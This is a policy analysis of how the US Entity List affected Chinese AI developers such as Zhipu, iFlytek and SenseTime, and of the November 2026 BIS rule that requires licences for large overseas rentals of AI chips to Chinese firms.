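Huawei stayed on the list, but its access to American goods changed greatly as BIS changed its licensing policy. The difference-in-differences studies mostly treat a firm as either listed or unlisted, so their averages combine years when BIS approved most license applications with years when it was much stricter. A future listing could do more or less damage than these averages suggest, depending on how BIS handles the applications.

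## What happened to the AI developers that were listed?

The best-known Chinese AI developers on the Entity List are all still in business, and one of them, Zhipu, makes some of the strongest open-weight models in the world (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Being listed seems to have hurt their foreign investment and research partnerships more than the quality of their models, although nobody knows how good the models would have been otherwise.

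### SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek

BIS listed SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in October 2019 because it believed they were helping the authorities monitor and repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime and Megvii specialised in face recognition, and iFlytek in speech recognition.

SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek all objected to being listed. SenseTime said it was deeply disappointed. Megvii said Xinjiang had provided about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. iFlytek said its daily operations would hardly change.

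iFlytek's prediction held up well. Its shares had traded in Shenzhen since 2008, so it did not depend on a foreign stock exchange, and its revenue rose from 10.1 billion yuan in 2019 to 23.3 billion in 2024. In October 2023, a year after BIS added footnote 4 to its entry, iFlytek and Huawei announced a cluster of about 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. iFlytek says it has since used Huawei hardware to train its Spark language models.

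SenseTime had more trouble raising money. In December 2021, as it prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it by adding it to a separate list. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and still raised about $740 million that month. Its revenue then fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023, before generative AI sales brought a partial recovery. Chinese cities had been cutting their spending on surveillance software, which explains the fall at least as well as SenseTime's 2019 Entity List listing does.

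SenseTime also kept building data centres. It read the listing narrowly, as allowing most of the group to buy American chips until the wider controls of October 2022. It said it had about 45,000 graphics processors by the end of 2023, but did not say how many came from Nvidia.

Megvii fared worst. It had applied to sell shares in Hong Kong less than two months before BIS added it to the Entity List. Goldman Sachs, one of the banks arranging the sale, said it was reconsidering its role, and the application lapsed in February 2020. Megvii then applied in Shanghai, waited more than three years, and withdrew in 2024. The Entity List probably contributed to the failure in Hong Kong, but it does not explain the failure in Shanghai well, because being targeted by the US is not much of a disadvantage there. Yin Qi, one of Megvii's founders, became chairman of StepFun, an unlisted developer of language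 models, in January 2026.

None of the three companies seems to have a language model that rivals the best Chinese ones. The listings may have caused this, but so may the industry's move away from face and speech recognition, where these companies had led. There is also no good unlisted company to compare them with, because BIS had listed all four of China's leading face recognition start-ups by the middle of 2020.

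### Zhipu's listing and financing

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. BIS listed it and nine related companies in January 2025. BIS explained the listing in a single sentence of the Federal Register notice (2025), stating that the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The notice does not describe any military project or customer.

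BIS named ten companies, which avoided the doubt that its entry for SenseTime had created. But it did not apply footnote 4 to Zhipu, so the listing did little to restrict simpler foreign-made chips.

*China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist* (Zhang, 2025) reported that Zhipu said the decision to list it had no factual basis. The company also said the listing would not hurt its business much because it already had all the core technology it needed, though it had a reason to play down bad news because it needed investors. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO* later reported that the listing had limited Zhipu's access to some American technology and suppliers.

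Zhipu's fundraising is better evidence of the listing's effect than its statements are. Investors had valued it at a little over 20 billion yuan, or $2.7 billion, shortly before it was added to the Entity List. In March 2025 it raised about 1.8 billion yuan from funds and companies linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. In January 2026 it sold shares in Hong Kong at a price that valued it at $6.7 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The sale raised about HK$4.35 billion. Linklaters (2026), which advised Zhipu, described the sale as the world's first stock market debut by a developer of large AI models.

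Five months later Zhipu was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas* (2026). That was more than three times what it had raised in Hong Kong.

Zhipu needs the money because it spends far more than it earns. Simply Wall St, an investment data service, put Zhipu's 2025 revenue at 724 million yuan, up 132% from the year before, and its net loss at 4.7 billion yuan, about 6.5 times its revenue. Caixin Global attributed the company's heavy losses in the first half of 2025 to development costs, especially computing power. The listing may have made computing power more expensive for Zhipu, but unlisted developers also spend enormous sums on it.

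### Did Zhipu switch to Huawei chips?

Zhipu has clearly moved a lot of its work to Chinese chips, but it is less certain that the company trained its best models without Nvidia chips. Training a large model demands more of the hardware than running the finished model for users (inference), because thousands of chips have to work closely together for weeks.

In January 2026 Zhipu said it had trained GLM-Image, a fairly small image generator, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The following month it released GLM-5, a language model with 744 billion parameters, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described as compatible with Huawei chips. A compatible model may still have been trained on other chips. Digital Applied, a technology vendor, reported that Zhipu had confirmed that GLM-5 runs on chips from Huawei, Moore Threads and Cambricon, but had not confirmed which chips it used for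 training.

Zhipu said it trained GLM-5.2, released in June, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Particle News' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.2 Open-Weight Model Trained on Huawei Chips*. If so, a listed developer has come close to the best American models without any American processors.

GLM-5.2 has exactly as many parameters as GLM-5, so Zhipu may have made it by training GLM-5 further. In that case, the claim would be fully true only if GLM-5 had also been trained on Huawei hardware. GLM-5.3, released in August, does not settle the matter, because it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and Zhipu attributes its gains to post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour and skills (TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026)).

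The evidence on inference is much stronger. Zhipu tested a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, by offering it to the public under another name and running it on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Zhipu AI shares jump* reported that the model processed more than 62 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, before its official release. That was a record for OpenRouter, an American marketplace for AI models.

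### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy is a non-profit research institute founded in 2018. BIS listed it in March 2025, along with Inspur's subsidiaries, and accused the academy of helping to develop large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The academy called the decision a mistake and demanded that Washington reverse it. Chen reported in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list* that the academy argued it was non-governmental and shared its results with the whole world. It had published about 200 models, which users had downloaded nearly 600 million times.

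Openness is a weak defence against the accusation, since an army can download a public model as easily as a university can. But it does limit what a listing can achieve, because American researchers and the academy can still use each other's published work.

The academy does not sell shares and depends heavily on public support, so the listing could not affect it the way the Treasury's list affected SenseTime. It has kept publishing models, including RoboBrain for controlling robots and Emu3.5 for combining text, images and video. Little public information exists about the chips it has used since the listing. General rankings of language models are also a poor guide to its standing, because much of its work is on specialised models and on software that helps AI run on different makes of chip.

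### Did listed developers fall behind?

Zhipu did not fall behind its unlisted Chinese rivals in the 13 months after its listing. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, Zhipu's GLM-5 had the highest score of any open-weight model in February 2026 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. This put it ahead of the open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team. The comparison leaves out Alibaba's and ByteDance's closed models.

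Later results also put Zhipu's models near the top. The table's scores for GLM-5.2 come from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and its scores for GLM-5.3 come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The American company Anthropic makes the Claude models.

| Zhipu model | Test | Zhipu's score | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AA-Briefcase: writing business documents | 1,266 | 1,356 | 1,587 |
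| GLM-5.2 | PostTrainBench: improving other AI models | 34.3% | 34.1% | 30.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Code Bench: programming | 34.5% | 29.5% | 39.5% |

AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, is the most useful of the three for comparing Zhipu with its Chinese rivals. GLM-5.2 came third overall and ahead of every other open-weight model. The scores are Elo ratings, and under the usual formula GLM-5.2 would beat Opus 4.8 in more than a third of comparisons but Fable 5 in only about one in seven. Code Bench deserves less weight because Zhipu designed it.

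Zhipu's models are also good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The US standards institute, NIST, judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks.

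Five months is less than the usual gap between Chinese and American models. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, cited a calculation by Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. That average includes both listed and unlisted developers. In a report, the House Select Committee on the CCP blames China's lag on weaker chips, which handicap every developer there.

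*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of the Qwen models from Alibaba, which is not listed. That was more than for any other model family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. But Alibaba had published more than 100 models in one Qwen generation, many small enough to run cheaply, so its lead in popularity probably owes more to this strategy than to Zhipu's listing.

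These comparisons cannot show what listing did to Zhipu. Without the listing, it might have been further ahead because of easier access to American hardware, or it might have received less money from Chinese cities. BIS also listed it partly because its research was advanced, so its later success is not very surprising.

Moonshot is perhaps the fairest comparison with Zhipu, because it is also a Beijing start-up with roots at Tsinghua and BIS has not listed it. But one pair of companies is not enough to separate the effect of a listing from differences in talent, strategy and luck. The gap in resources is even wider between Zhipu and Alibaba, which promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, about 25 times what Zhipu hopes to raise in Shanghai.

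The chip controls also apply to the unlisted developers, so the comparison can only measure the extra effect of being listed, which was probably small in 2025. Developers could also rent computing power abroad.

Some Chinese developers may have caught up partly by copying American models. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that major developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from these models and reproduce their abilities. A listing is badly suited to preventing this, because the developer takes text from a website and does not need a supplier to ship it anything.

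### The stalled listing of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model alarmed American investors in January 2025, came close to joining Zhipu on the list. In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the End-User Review Committee had approved DeepSeek's listing the year before. It had also approved listing CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, and more than 100 other companies. The Commerce Department had not published any of these listings, so none had taken effect.

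At least 75 of the companies worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Several others were due for listing because they had supplied parts or services for Russian drones that came down in Poland in September 2025. Officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the delay, but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis".

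The episode showed a weakness in the procedure. Because the Commerce Department controls publication, it can stop a listing without winning the committee's vote, appealing the result, or giving a public reason.

DeepSeek was still not on the list in early December 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, when BIS resumed additions in November, it named only companies in Southeast Asia. BIS could therefore act against suspected chip diversion without naming a company in China.

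The administration had shown less restraint with the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which does not restrict exports. The Wire China counted 54 new companies in the 2026 edition, published soon after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. The law requires the Pentagon to publish that list every year, whereas BIS can leave an approved addition to the Entity List unpublished.

### Should BIS list DeepSeek?

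Supporters of listing DeepSeek point mainly to its conduct. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that the company had supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to obtain advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting capabilities from its Claude models.

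Nine members of Congress made a similar case in December 2025, but they asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its own list. They cited procurement documents in which the Chinese military requested tools built on DeepSeek's models, and police systems that used the models to analyse video and compile case files (Lokmat Times' *Nine US lawmakers urge War Department to list Chinese tech firms*). Anyone can build on an open-weight model, so the documents show that the military wanted DeepSeek's technology, but not that DeepSeek supplied it. The alleged use of shell companies would be a much better ground for listing, but officials have not published the evidence.

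Leaving DeepSeek off the list may also be unfair to other companies, such as Zhipu. BIS justified listing Zhipu with one general sentence, and the public allegations against DeepSeek are more specific. While DeepSeek stays off the list, it can get ordinary American servers and software more easily than Zhipu can, and the same would apply to H200s if sales to China resume.

Those who would rather wait to list DeepSeek can argue that a listing would achieve little. DeepSeek already faces the chip controls, and in November BIS restricted remote access by Chinese AI firms without having to name them. The House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed that change in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A listing would not remove DeepSeek's models from the internet, and Zhipu's record suggests that a capable developer can carry on after being listed without much visible harm.

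Blacklisting DeepSeek could seriously harm American manufacturers, because China supplies most of the rare earths they use and restricted those exports days after the Affiliates Rule appeared. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the delay a positive signal for US-China relations.

These are reasonable grounds for postponing DeepSeek's listing, but much less convincing ones for postponing the whole batch. Every American supplier has heard of DeepSeek and can guess that selling to it is risky, but may not know that an obscure trading company sells drone parts to Russia or Nvidia chips to universities. One of Reuters' sources likewise said that it was more important to list the lesser-known companies. BIS could have published those names first, although Beijing might have objected to a long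 list of small companies too.

### What the delay does to the threat

A threat of listing can influence a developer only if the developer expects its own behaviour to matter. The delay taught DeepSeek that its behaviour did not matter. The committee had decided that DeepSeek's conduct justified a listing, but the listing was delayed because of a trade negotiation in which DeepSeek had no part. A developer in this position has little reason to cut its military ties but a strong interest in the truce continuing.

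The threat of new listings may still deter Beijing from restricting rare earths again, because both governments know that Washington can quickly publish the ones it has approved. But using listings as a threat makes it harder to argue that each one is a judgement about one company's behaviour.

Delay also removes the advantage of surprise. DeepSeek and CXMT have known since June 2026 at the latest that the committee approved their listings, so they have had time to stockpile goods or move business to another company. Philip Luck of CSIS compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole, in which the player has to keep hitting. Listings are unlikely to work well this way if the next target is known six months in advance.

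### Domestic chips, investors and customers

A listing gives a developer a strong incentive to use Chinese chips, which can help the companies that make them. When Zhipu adapts its models to Huawei's Ascend processors, Huawei gains a demanding customer that finds faults and improves the software. Other Chinese developers can then benefit from the work. But unlisted developers are also moving toward Chinese chips, because the general chip controls and Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese products affect them too.

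Being listed also cannot fully explain why Chinese developers turned towards open models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studied forks, which are copies of a software project that a developer makes in order to use or change it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for language-model projects associated with China, but by only 0.012 for American ones. Other events at about the same time could have contributed to these changes. The study also found that both Zhipu and Moonshot had moved to more open strategies, although BIS has listed only Zhipu.

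Foreign investment is harder to replace than Zhipu's successful share sale suggests. In 2024 a fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, invested in Zhipu. After BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, the company relied much more visibly on Chinese local governments. However, American investors might have stayed away even without the listing, because a US rule restricting investment in Chinese AI companies had taken effect two weeks earlier, on 2 January.

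Research partnerships have suffered more directly. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended a five-year collaboration with iFlytek early, in 2020, after BIS had listed the company. When BIS listed Zhipu, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that Zhipu would also lose partners and business confidence. The fall in patents among listed firms with American collaborators suggests that losing a university partner may do lasting harm to research.

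Overseas customers have been less cautious. Americans can legally use a listed company's models because the list restricts only what they supply to the company. By Zhipu's count, downloads of its open models rose from over 30 million when BIS listed it to more than 45 million when it sold shares a year later. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

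Some large companies may avoid Zhipu for legal or political reasons, and those decisions rarely become public. The record traffic for GLM-5.3-Flash is not good evidence that customers didn't care about the listing, because Zhipu was still hiding its name from them.

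## Can a listed developer rent the chips it cannot buy?

For years a listed developer could legally rent restricted AI chips abroad, because a listing restricts shipments and renting a chip over the internet doesn't involve shipping it. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence for large rentals to Chinese developers, whether or not they are on the Entity List. Smaller rentals still don't need one.

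### Why a listing did not cover renting

When a developer rents chips, the hardware stays in someone else's data centre. The developer uploads its data and software and downloads the result, such as a trained model. The Entity List restricts sending items to a listed party, so the legal question is whether the data centre's operator has sent the developer anything.

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that put the supply of computing capacity through the cloud outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that foreign customers used on an American server but could not download. A provider that also sent its customer controlled software or technology would still be exporting it.

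The opinion dates from long before anyone trained large language models on rented chips, and it had an odd result once the chip controls arrived. A Chinese cloud company needed a licence to obtain restricted chips for a data centre in Singapore, and an earlier version of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules used such a company to illustrate the headquarters test. But a Singaporean cloud company could buy the same chips and rent them to Chinese customers, even those on the Entity List, because the cloud company was the buyer and BIS did not treat remote customers as receiving the chips.

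BIS did set some limits in a May 2025 policy statement, which warned sellers that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud company would train AI models for Chinese firms for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A year later, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* was still advising data centre operators to check this statement when they took on new clients or added capacity. But the limits were narrow because they depended on the model's purpose and the seller's knowledge, and a listing would not have established either. BIS had listed iFlytek, for instance, over surveillance in Xinjiang, which was not one of the uses covered by the statement.

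### Who rented, and who was listed

The best evidence of a listed developer renting restricted chips concerns iFlytek. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek had been renting access to Nvidia's A100, a chip that suppliers could no longer send to China without a licence. The rented chips may have been in China, since Chinese cloud companies had bought A100s before the controls began. The newspaper also reported that SenseTime had obtained restricted components, but through intermediaries that bought them.

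In August 2024, Reuters examined more than 50 Chinese tender documents from the previous year. At least 11 Chinese organisations, many linked to the state, had sought restricted American technology or AI services through the cloud, and four named Amazon's cloud business as the provider. Shenzhen University used a Chinese intermediary and spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon account with access to A100s and the newer H100s. Amazon said it complied with American law, which is plausible given the 2009 opinion.

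An institute in Suzhou that belongs to the University of Science and Technology of China issued a much larger tender, to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. A computing company in Hefei won the contract in April 2024. BIS listed the university the following month, partly over its work on quantum technology, so the rental was arranged before the listing. The servers were probably in China.

The biggest known rentals abroad involve developers that are not on the Entity List. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia as a customer of Indosat. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had secured most of the capacity of about 15,000 Blackwell chips belonging to Datasection, a Japanese company with a data centre near Osaka. The contracts, worth more than $1.2 billion, went through a third party. Tencent was by then on the Pentagon's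 list of Chinese military companies, which did not restrict the rental either.

ByteDance, also unlisted, was an early and heavy user of overseas cloud providers. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that the company had "unfettered access" to AI chips abroad through these providers. The practical obstacles were small. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet would have taken too long. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. The newspaper did not name the employer, so it is unclear whether it was listed.

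Kimi K3, a model from the unlisted developer Moonshot, made the issue urgent in the summer of 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that BIS was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, and credited Kimi K3 with exposing the gap in the controls. The review shows that officials took overseas chip rental seriously, but it does not establish how much of Kimi K3's training took place abroad or on which chips.

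The public record contains many large rentals by unlisted developers and very few by listed ones. Cloud companies may have turned listed developers away, or listed developers may have hidden their identities by renting through intermediaries. The record doesn't show which happened, but the law did not require cloud companies to refuse listed developers.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the new rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). "Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

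The rule still controls the physical chips, and it requires a licence when someone supplies them for a particular use. Wiley therefore reads it as narrowing the 2009 position without completely overturning it. News summaries such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describe the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is useful shorthand but not quite accurate.

Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 1,000 H100s and plans to rent them all to a laboratory in Beijing. Before the rule, the server maker could generally fill the order without a licence. It now needs one under section 744.24 of the EAR if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. The headquarters test works as it does for chip sales, so the laboratory could not avoid the requirement by signing the contract through a subsidiary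 in Dublin.

As with a listing, the server maker can't protect itself by not asking about its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. These checks will be difficult when a customer rents through a reseller, as Tencent reportedly did in Japan.

Computing power is significant when the chips in a single data centre, or in several linked ones, have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Splitting the chips between Osaka and Tokyo would therefore not avoid the limit if the laboratory used them as one system.

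The Japanese company would also need a licence if it first rented its chips to local carmakers and switched to the Beijing laboratory two years later. The EAR treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item. An operator that had bought the chips second-hand and had never dealt with an American supplier would have the same duty.

Sellers also can't use the exemption for foreign-made products with little American content to supply a server containing a covered American chip if they know the server is for a large Chinese rental.

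Operators that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews all these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for applications to sell the same chips directly to a Chinese company's foreign unit. A data centre may therefore be allowed to rent a Chinese developer chips that the data centre's suppliers would not normally be allowed to sell to that developer.

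Finally, the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show a user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same security threat. The exemption is valuable to companies like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. But the same chips can train language models, so an operator may struggle to prove that a customer has used them only for recommendations.

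### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition uses the speed for ordinary, dense calculations. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers, so anyone who started from the advertised speed would calculate only half as many chips.

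The table uses Nvidia's published specifications. The GB200 combines Blackwell chips with Nvidia CPUs, and its Blackwell chips run a little faster than the standalone B200.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | About 760 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | About 330 |
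| Blackwell chip in a GB200 system | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 | 300 |

INF Tech's arrangement would come to nearly eight times the limit. Indosat bought 32 GB200 racks with 72 Blackwell chips each, for a total of 2,304 chips with a combined TPP of about 92 million. If INF Tech used only four of the racks, and no other Chinese company used the rest, the total would be 11.5 million, just below the limit.

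| Renter | On the Entity List at the time? | Reported rental | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | Yes | A100s, number unknown | Unknown |
| Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China | No, but BIS listed the university a month later | 4,000 A100s | 1.7 |
| Shenzhen University | No | An Amazon account costing about $28,000 | Probably far below 1 |
| INF Tech | No | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | 7.7 |
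| Tencent | No | Most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips | Up to 45 |
| Moonshot | No | Unknown | Unknown |

The multiples only indicate scale, since all these rentals began before the rule and the Suzhou institute's chips were probably in China. The figure for Tencent assumes that the company used every chip and that all of them were B200s.

The threshold is low compared with what the leading developers use, but a developer could stay below it and still train a model that would have been among the best in the world in late 2024. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A cluster of 760 H100s could supply that many hours in about five months. The comparison leaves out failed experiments and later training, and frontier models in late 2026 need far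 more computing power.

Suppliers have become stricter than the law. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms. A neocloud renting 50 chips to a small Chinese start-up would be far below the threshold but could still lose its supplier. This is a sensible precaution for the supplier, because refusing to deal with anyone who has Chinese customers is easier than checking how much each of those customers uses.

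The early effects appear to be large. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis data showing $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The eventual loss will probably be much smaller, because delayed contracts may still go ahead if BIS grants licences, and operators may find other customers for the chips.

### What a listing still adds for a renter

The rule applies to companies from particular countries, so listing a Chinese developer does not change whether a licence is needed. Zhipu is listed and Moonshot is not, but both are based in Beijing. If either wants to rent 2,000 H100s in Japan, the operator's supplier needs a licence, but not under this rule if the developer wants only 200 and the data centre has no other Chinese customers.

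BIS has listed many companies in Pakistan, which is not in Group D:5, so a listed Pakistani developer could rent any number of chips in Japan without triggering section 744.24, although it could not buy one without a licence.

A listing still has some effects on a developer that rents chips. The clearest comes from the H200 rule of January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), which requires approved Chinese buyers to screen their remote users. An unlisted developer might be able to rent H200s from an approved cloud company in China, but Zhipu, which is listed, could not.

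Private contracts can forbid rentals that the law allows. Amazon's standard cloud agreement requires customers to promise that they are not on the Entity List or other restricted lists. A listed developer that opened an account in its own name would break the agreement, and Amazon could close the account. The promise is less useful when a reseller holds the account and the developer's name does not appear.

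A listing may also affect licensing. Case-by-case review lets officials approve a rental to one Chinese company and refuse a similar one to another. A past finding that a customer threatens national security is an obvious reason to refuse. BIS has not published any decisions under the new rule, so it is unclear how much a listing will matter.

The listing applies in full if the developer takes possession of hardware. Some data centres let customers install their own servers and charge them for space and electricity. A listed developer that did this would own and use the servers, so its supplier would need a licence to provide even one.

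### The remaining gaps

The most surprising gap is for chips rented in data centres inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American cloud company that buys chips for a data centre in Texas does none of these, even if its customer is in Shanghai. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's advanced chips from Oracle in the United States. That year the Biden administration proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it left office without finalising it.

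This gap is less alarming than it looks because American officials can subpoena a Texas company's records or order it to stop renting out the chips, and it has more to lose by angering them than a small operator in Malaysia does. But the gap fits badly with the rule's purpose, since a model trained in Texas is as useful to its owner as one trained in Malaysia.

Developers can also stay under the threshold by spreading their work across sites. The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese developer could in principle rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies. Answering users' questions is much easier to split this way than training a large model, because each site can run its own copy of the model. Training requires the chips to exchange data constantly, which is very slow across ordinary internet connections. If the developer joined the sites into one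 system to solve this problem, they might count as linked.

How the threshold applies to several Chinese customers in one data centre is less certain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes of computing power for "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in others. If each customer had a separate allowance, a large data centre could legally serve dozens of Chinese start-ups. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and to comment on how the totals work. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a cautious operator would add together the computing power used by all its Chinese customers.

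US controls on chips designed abroad are weaker in practice than in law. The foreign direct product rule can cover a Chinese chip if its manufacturer used American tools, and BIS warned in May 2025 that several of Huawei's Ascend processors probably fell under US controls. But if Huawei supplies its own chips to a data centre in Malaysia and rents them to Chinese developers, there is no American supplier who could stop the deal by refusing to take part. The main constraint is that Huawei has struggled to make enough chips even for customers in China.

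### Does BIS have the authority?

ECRA gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items. A computing service is not obviously an item, and the 2009 opinion was based on that point. The new rule largely avoids this problem because it regulates how the chips are used, and ECRA lets BIS control end uses. The rule has a solid legal basis when a company ships new chips to a data centre that plans to serve Chinese customers.

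BIS's legal basis is less secure for chips already in place. If a data centre in Japan was legally serving a Chinese company in October 2026 and continues to do so, nobody has exported anything and the use has not changed. This may be why BIS threatens such operators with future restrictions instead of declaring that they will be breaking the law. Cutting an operator off from its next generation of chips would be a powerful penalty in any case.

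BIS also made claims about older deployments that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". They concern the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule existed. Operators could make a strong reply by citing the 2009 and 2014 opinions and the May 2026 guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which let genuine operators keep using their existing chips. According to Baker McKenzie, that permission lasted only "until further notice", and BIS never defined "genuine operator". The guidance therefore protects operators more against claims about past deployments than against new restrictions.

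A cloud company that sued would face the same obstacle as a listed firm, and would probably have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. That would be hard to show if the case concerned new shipments, and somewhat easier if it concerned chips that had not moved and whose use had not changed.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about whether BIS can restrict chip rental. It would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets BIS control, so BIS could require a licence when a foreign person of concern uses a controlled chip over the internet, without having to find an export or a change of use. The act could therefore cover data centres in the United States, and BIS could use it to stop a listed developer from renting controlled chips at all. BIS would still have to write rules to do either.

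The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, reintroduced it in 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It was still not law in early December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among the further legislation on the way. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next one. The large House majority suggests they would have a good chance, but the November rule may make the bill seem less urgent.

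### Should renting have stayed open?

Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026) that the Malaysian data centres serving Chinese developers were mostly the product of an earlier system that Washington had chosen for good reasons. In his view, renting was a compromise that kept the chips outside China while letting American companies profit from Chinese demand.

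One argument for the compromise is that renting is easier to observe than smuggling. A cloud company knows who pays its bills and roughly how many chips each customer uses, and it can keep records for investigators. Nobody has this information about a server smuggled to Shenzhen. But American officials made little use of this advantage. BIS was still trying to map the rentals in August 2026, 17 years after its first cloud opinion, and developers often rented through resellers rather than directly from the data centre. A reporting requirement could have produced much better information without restricting anyone.

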